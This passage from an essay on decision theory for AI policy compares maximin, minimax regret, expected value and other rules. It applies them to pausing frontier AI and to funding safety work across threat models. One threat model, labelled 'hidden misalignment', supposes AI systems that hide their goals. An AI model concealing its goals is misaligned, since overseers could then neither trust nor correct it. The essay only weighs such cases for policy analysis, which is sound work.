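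The chance of compliance that a government should require before pausing depends on how likely it thinks high danger is. With a credence of 0.6 in high danger, pausing has the higher expected value if rivals are more than 40 percent likely to comply when danger is high. The tools that employees requested for pacing development could raise this chance. In June, Anthropic similarly suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, which would need the leading companies' participation and a credible way for them to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

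Amodei nevertheless wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the first reason as an objection to pausing without China. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Considering that case means dropping the middle column of the pause table. The table below compares the rules' answers with that column, without it, and in the version where continuing is worth 90 when rivals defect.

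| Version of the table | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value favours pausing if | Maximality, with x from 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Continue | Pause | x is above 0.24 | Either |
| Continuing pays 90 if rivals defect | Continue | Continue | x is above 0.52 | Continue |
| Rivals cannot defect | Pause | Pause | x is above 0.27 | Either |

The thresholds in the first two rows assume that the other two credences are equal. In the last row, x is the credence that the danger is high.

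If no one defects, maximin and minimax regret both favour a pause. Amodei could still oppose one for his other reasons. If he thinks careful developers can make the danger small, his credence in high danger may be below 0.27, in which case expected value would favour continuing. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it were unsafe.

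The table does not include Amodei's own proposal, which is to slow down without stopping. Suppose slowing down has a payoff of 60 if rivals comply, 27 if they defect and 90 if the danger is low. If it is added to the original table, its largest regret is 10, so it ranks above a full pause under minimax regret. With credences of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35 in those three cases, it also has the highest expected value. But the minimax regret ranking holds only if the payoff when rivals comply is above 55, which depends on whether safety research can achieve in a year or two most of what it would in a longer pause.

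A disagreement about one payoff can matter as much as the choice of rule. In the original table, two governments with the same beliefs disagree because one uses maximin and the other minimax regret. Two governments that both use minimax regret will disagree just as sharply if one thinks continuing is worth 30 when rivals defect and the other thinks it is worth 90. Switching rules would not settle this dispute, which is about whether a country that wins the race would still control what it had built.

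## Can one rule be justified over the others?

One way to compare the rules is to list conditions that any good rule should meet and check which rules meet them. Milnor did this in *Games Against Nature* (1951) for four rules that need no credences: equal weighting, maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret. He wrote the paper as a RAND memorandum and published it in a book in 1954.

### Milnor's ten conditions

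| Condition | What it requires | Rules that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the bets, allowing ties | None |
| Symmetry | The names and order of the bets and threat models make no difference | None |
| Strong domination | A bet that pays more than another under every threat model ranks above it | None |
| Continuity | If one bet stays ahead of another while the payoffs move gradually towards some final values, it does not fall behind at those values | None |
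| Linearity | Changing the unit or zero point of the payoff scale does not change the ranking | None |
| Row adjunction | Adding a bet does not change how the old bets rank against each other | Minimax regret |
| Column linearity | Adding the same number to every payoff in a column does not change the ranking | Maximin, Hurwicz's rule |
| Column duplication | Adding a copy of a column does not change the ranking | Equal weighting |
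| Convexity | An even mixture of two equally ranked bets is at least as good as either | Hurwicz's rule |
| Special row adjunction | Adding a dominated bet does not change how the old bets rank | None |

Two of these violations have already come up. Splitting visible failures in two changed the choice under equal weighting from C to B, and adding a drastic plan that nobody would fund changed the choice under minimax regret from C to D.

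Maximin and Hurwicz's rule both violate column linearity. Suppose every bet's payoff under hidden misalignment rises by 60 points. The worst payoffs become 45 for A, 50 for B, 60 for C and 65 for D, so maximin switches from A to D. Hurwicz's rule, with equal weight on the worst and best payoffs, switches from B to C. Hurwicz's rule also violates convexity. With the same weights, A and D both score 50, but putting half the money into each scores 46.25 because the split evens out the high payoffs that the rule gives weight to.

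The usual argument for column linearity is that some luck is irrelevant to the choice. For example, if the money might arrive too late to matter, the funder should choose as if it were sure to arrive in time. A follower of maximin can answer that such luck changes which threat model is worst, and that they care about the worst case.

### Why no rule meets all ten

Any rule that meets ordering, symmetry, row adjunction and column linearity must rank B and D as tied. B's payoffs are 20, 95 and 50, and D's are 20, 65 and 80. By symmetry, the funder can rearrange each bet's payoffs from lowest to highest without making the bet better or worse, which gives 20, 50 and 95 for B, and 20, 65 and 80 for D. Column linearity then allows the funder to subtract 20 from both first payoffs, 50 from both second payoffs and 80 from both third payoffs. This leaves B with 0, 0 and 15, and D with 0, 15 and 0.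 These are the same payoffs in a different order, so the two bets tie. Row adjunction ensures that they still tie when other bets are on the list.

Repeating these steps makes any two bets tie if their payoffs have the same total. Strong domination then ranks a bet with a higher total above one with a lower total, so equal weighting is the only rule left. Maskin (1979) restates this theorem of Milnor's in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*. But equal weighting violates column duplication, so no rule can meet all ten conditions.

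Expected value with unequal credences violates symmetry instead. It meets the other nine conditions, provided that splitting a threat model also splits the credence in it. Symmetry is reasonable only if the funder has no evidence that one threat model is more likely than another, so the theorem does not count against a funder who has such evidence.

### Does every rule depend on how threat models are split?

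In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that the standard objection to equal weighting would rule out too much, because it applies to every plausible rule for people without credences. His proof starts with two bets whose payoffs under two threat models are (2, 1) and (1, 2).

1. By symmetry, the two bets tie.
2. Split the second threat model in two, so that the payoffs become (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). If splitting makes no difference, the bets still tie.
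3. Add a third bet with payoffs of (2, 2, 1). These are the payoffs of (1, 2, 2) in a different order, so those two tie.
4. It follows that (2, 1, 1) ties with (2, 2, 1), even though the second bet dominates the first.

Maximin and Hurwicz's rule produce this tie, because both bets have a worst payoff of 1 and a best payoff of 2. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents a simplified version of a theorem that Hurwicz proved in 1951 and later tidied up with Kenneth Arrow. In this version, a rule that is unaffected by splitting and meets three other conditions much like Milnor's can depend only on each bet's best and worst payoffs. A reader of that post suggested that this is because people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to weigh the payoffs in between.

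A funder could discard dominated bets before applying maximin, but the ranking of two bets would then depend on what else was on the list. If (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) were the only options, both would be acceptable. Adding (2, 2, 1) would rule out (2, 1, 1), which it dominates, but not (1, 2, 2).

Gustafsson's argument removes a reason for preferring maximin to equal weighting, but equal weighting remains just as arbitrary. He considers treating two states as distinct whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them, but concedes that this would probably produce an enormous number of states.

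### Being led in a circle

Another test is to follow a rule through several decisions in a row. The three bets that minimax regret ranked in a circle, here called X, Y and Z, have payoffs of (10, 20, 40), (40, 10, 20) and (20, 40, 10). Compared two at a time, Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z.

Suppose the funder has committed to X and can switch bets for a fee that lowers every payoff by 1 point. They pay to switch from X to Y, then from Y to Z, then from Z back to X. Their payoffs are now (7, 17, 37), 3 points lower under every threat model than if they had never switched. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

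A funder who knows that all three offers are coming can reason backward. If they held Z, they would take the last offer and end up with (7, 17, 37). The second offer is therefore a choice between that result and keeping Y, which pays (39, 9, 19) after one fee. Keeping Y has a largest regret of 18, compared with 32 for accepting the offer, so they keep Y. Reasoning backward protects funders who can foresee the offers, but not a committee that receives unexpected proposals every year.

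Planning ahead also weakens the case in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010), where two bets together guarantee $5 but someone with imprecise credences may refuse both. Elga first thought that worst-case expected value could permit this too, but withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012). Someone who follows that rule will take the second bet if they took the first, because the pair guarantees $5, and will refuse it if they refused the first. Looking ahead, they see a choice between $5 and nothing, and take both bets.

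The case therefore counts against maximality and similar permissive rules. But Elga admits that he has no further argument for his main premise, that a perfectly rational person would not refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

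A funder who plans ahead can also lose money. The funder with the coin gamble would pay to avoid hearing whether the coin matched the threat model, because a match would lead them to swap the gamble for $40. By their own standards, it would have been better to hear the announcement for free and keep the gamble anyway. Sticking to a plan in this way is called *resolute choice*. It saves the fee, but after hearing of a match, the funder would have to turn down $40 to keep a gamble worth $10 under their rule.

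Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that most economists would consider such aversion to information absurd or irrational. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these results come from trade-offs that arise naturally when people do not know the probabilities.

Someone who maximises expected value with a single set of credences, and updates them in the standard way, avoids both problems. They have one ranking of the options, so they never pay for a series of trades that leaves them back where they started, and they can always ignore free information that doesn't help. This is an advantage of expected value for an individual, but a committee can lose it even if every member maximises expected value, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

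Institutions have ways to be resolute. A funder that signs a two-year contract for B cannot drop B halfway through to start on C. The contract also prevents the funder from responding to good evidence that B was a mistake, unless its terms allow for that.

### What the complete class theorem shows

People sometimes cite Wald's *complete class theorem* as proof that everyone should maximise expected value. In its simplest form, the theorem covers a finite list of threat models and a funder who can mix bets freely. Every undominated option then has the highest expected value, or ties for it, under at least one set of credences.

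Bet F shows why mixing matters, since no single bet dominates it but an even split between B and C does.

The theorem implies that a funder who avoids dominated options will choose as if maximising expected value, whichever rule they use. This includes the maximin funder, who chooses A just as an expected-value maximiser would if certain that AI will hide its goals. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer expected value to maximin in a single decision. It also does not show that the funder has the credences their choice implies, or any evidence for them.

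The implied credences can change from one decision to the next. When every payoff under hidden misalignment rises by 60 points, maximin switches from A to D. No fixed set of credences could make A the only best bet before the change and D the only best bet after it, because the change raises every bet's expected value by the same amount. To use the theorem against maximin, a critic must also assume that credences should not change without evidence. A follower of maximin can reject that assumption because they never claimed to have credences.

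### Fitting the rule to the decision

If every rule must violate some condition, a funder can ask which violation would do the least damage. *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of TU Delft teaching slides, favours equal weighting because the lecturer considers row adjunction particularly important in his field and column duplication not important at all.

In AI safety, whether one rule can be justified over the others depends partly on who lists the bets and the threat models. Minimax regret is riskier if applicants control the list of bets, while equal weighting and maximin are riskier if advocates control the list of threat models.

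TU Delft's slides also match rules to jobs, suggesting maximin for people in charge of health, security or safety, and minimax regret for elected officials who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. This matching is too crude for AI policy, where maximin can favour continuing over pausing, as it did in the original pause table.

Sunstein's questions about how bad the worst case is and what we would give up to avoid it are more useful, because they are about the payoffs. But judging whether caution gives up too much may again depend on credences. A funder might reject A in favour of C because A's extra protection under hidden misalignment seems to give up too much under the other two threat models. If hidden misalignment had a probability of 90 percent, the trade would look very good. Someone who is sure that A is too cautious is probably assuming that hidden misalignment is less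 likely than that.

### What makes a choice right, and how to make one

Philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes a choice correct, from a *decision procedure*, which is a way of making the choice. Thorstad illustrates the difference with default options in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*. People may do fairly well by accepting the default, but nobody would defend the theory that an option is right because it is the default.

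Thorstad treats Robust Decision Making (RDM) and similar methods as heuristic procedures for institutions. They leave out some relevant information to concentrate on what matters most, and they give detailed guidance on building models and searching for new options. One of his examples is London's flood wall. Planners had to decide how high to build it to last until 2100, although climate models could not reliably predict local water levels that far ahead.

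A simpler heuristic would be quicker to apply than RDM. Cisco, for example, had a rule of buying only companies with 75 or fewer employees, at least 75 percent of them engineers. But such a rule helps with only one kind of decision, whereas RDM can be useful wherever analysts understand a problem well enough to model it. Thorstad argues that institutions are better able than individuals to put in the effort RDM requires. He thinks RDM also suits institutions because they deliberate in groups, face higher stakes and have a greater need to explain their decisions.

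On this view, someone could accept expected value as the criterion and still tell a grant committee to use minimax regret. The advice would make sense if committees estimated credences so badly that their errors did more harm than ignoring probabilities would. Which procedure works best is then partly an empirical question. As a small example, minimax regret came close to the lowest average cost in Anderson and Zachary's test with random costs.

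But someone who believes that the worst case matters in itself would not judge the rules by their average results. The distinction therefore mainly helps people who agree about what makes a choice right but disagree about how to make it.

### Spreading credence over rules

A funder who can't decide between the rules might treat which rule is right as one more uncertainty. William MacAskill has argued that people can reasonably divide their credence among decision theories and hedge between them. His main cases concern rival versions of expected value, but the idea could also apply to maximin and minimax regret.

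Suppose the funder has a credence of 0.5 in expected value and 0.25 in each of maximin and minimax regret. C falls short of each rule's top choice by 2.5, 10 and 0 points respectively, a credence-weighted average of 3.75. B falls short by 0, 20 and 10, an average of 7.5. A and D do worse, so the funder should choose C. If the other two rules split the remaining credence equally, the funder should choose B only when the credence in expected value is above 0.8.

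This calculation assumes that a shortfall of 1 point matters equally under every rule. All the figures are percentage points, but a point of worst payoff and a point of expected value measure different things. The donor who averaged scores from two attitudes to risk had a similar problem.

Giving each rule a vote avoids comparing scores across rules, but the majority preferences can form a circle. For example, suppose three bets have payoffs of (25, 75, 0), (40, 40, 10) and (15, 65, 5), and the voters are maximin, equal weighting and Hurwicz's rule with three quarters of the weight on the worst payoff. Two of the three rules prefer the first bet to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first.

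Averaging over rules could also lead to an infinite regress. It applies expected value to the rules themselves, which a follower of maximin has no reason to accept. They might prefer the bet whose largest shortfall under any rule is smallest. The funder would then be unsure which of the two methods to use, and could need a third to decide.

Sometimes the levels agree and the funder can stop. In the running table, C's largest shortfall is 10, compared with 15 for A and 20 for B and D, so the cautious method also selects C. When the levels disagree, the funder has to stop somewhere without further justification. Because of this regress, hedging can't be a neutral way to settle the dispute between the rules. That doesn't make hedging a mistake, since any reasoning about how to decide has the same problem.

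### Donors and public bodies

A private donor can act on their own credences and attitude to risk, but a public agency must spend money on behalf of people who disagree about both. For example, an agency might answer to three groups of equal size, each of which ranks the bets by expected value using its own credences.

| Credences (hidden misalignment, visible failures, gradual loss) | A | B | C | D |
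|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 51.5 | 66.5 | 64 | 60.5 |
| Group 2: 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 43.75 | 35.75 | 42 | 35.75 |
| Group 3: 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 49 | 60.5 | 63 | 69.5 |

The groups favour B, A and D respectively, and all three rank C second. C has the highest average, at 56.3, so the agency could reasonably fund it even though a donor with any one of these sets of credences would choose a different bet.

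Approval voting, which Mogensen and Thorstad use to defend robust satisficing, can also apply to real groups. If each group approves any bet with an expected value of at least 62, C gets two approvals, B and D get one each, and A gets none. Lowering the standard to 60 ties B, C and D at two approvals each, so the result depends on a standard that someone still has to choose.

Averaging has a different weakness. It gives each group's credences equal weight, even if the group has never looked at the evidence. Relying on experts instead would bring back the problem of how to pool their views.

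Experts also can't settle how cautious the agency should be. Manski cites the economist Paul Samuelson's view that society, not the economist, should specify what counts as social welfare. In practice, researchers often combine guesses about society's values, studies of what people prefer and assumptions that make the calculations manageable. An analyst who selects maximin for an agency makes a similar choice on the public's behalf and should at least say so.

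Manski also observes that conclusions based on weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while stronger assumptions may provoke sharp disputes. An agency therefore has a reason to publish the range of credences under which each bet does best, even if its director privately has an exact figure. If several bets remain, a donor could pick one, but an agency would need a vote or an official with the authority to choose.

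A donor who backs only research on hidden goals can expect other donors to cover the remaining threat models, but a government writing its country's only law on AI has to consider all of them.
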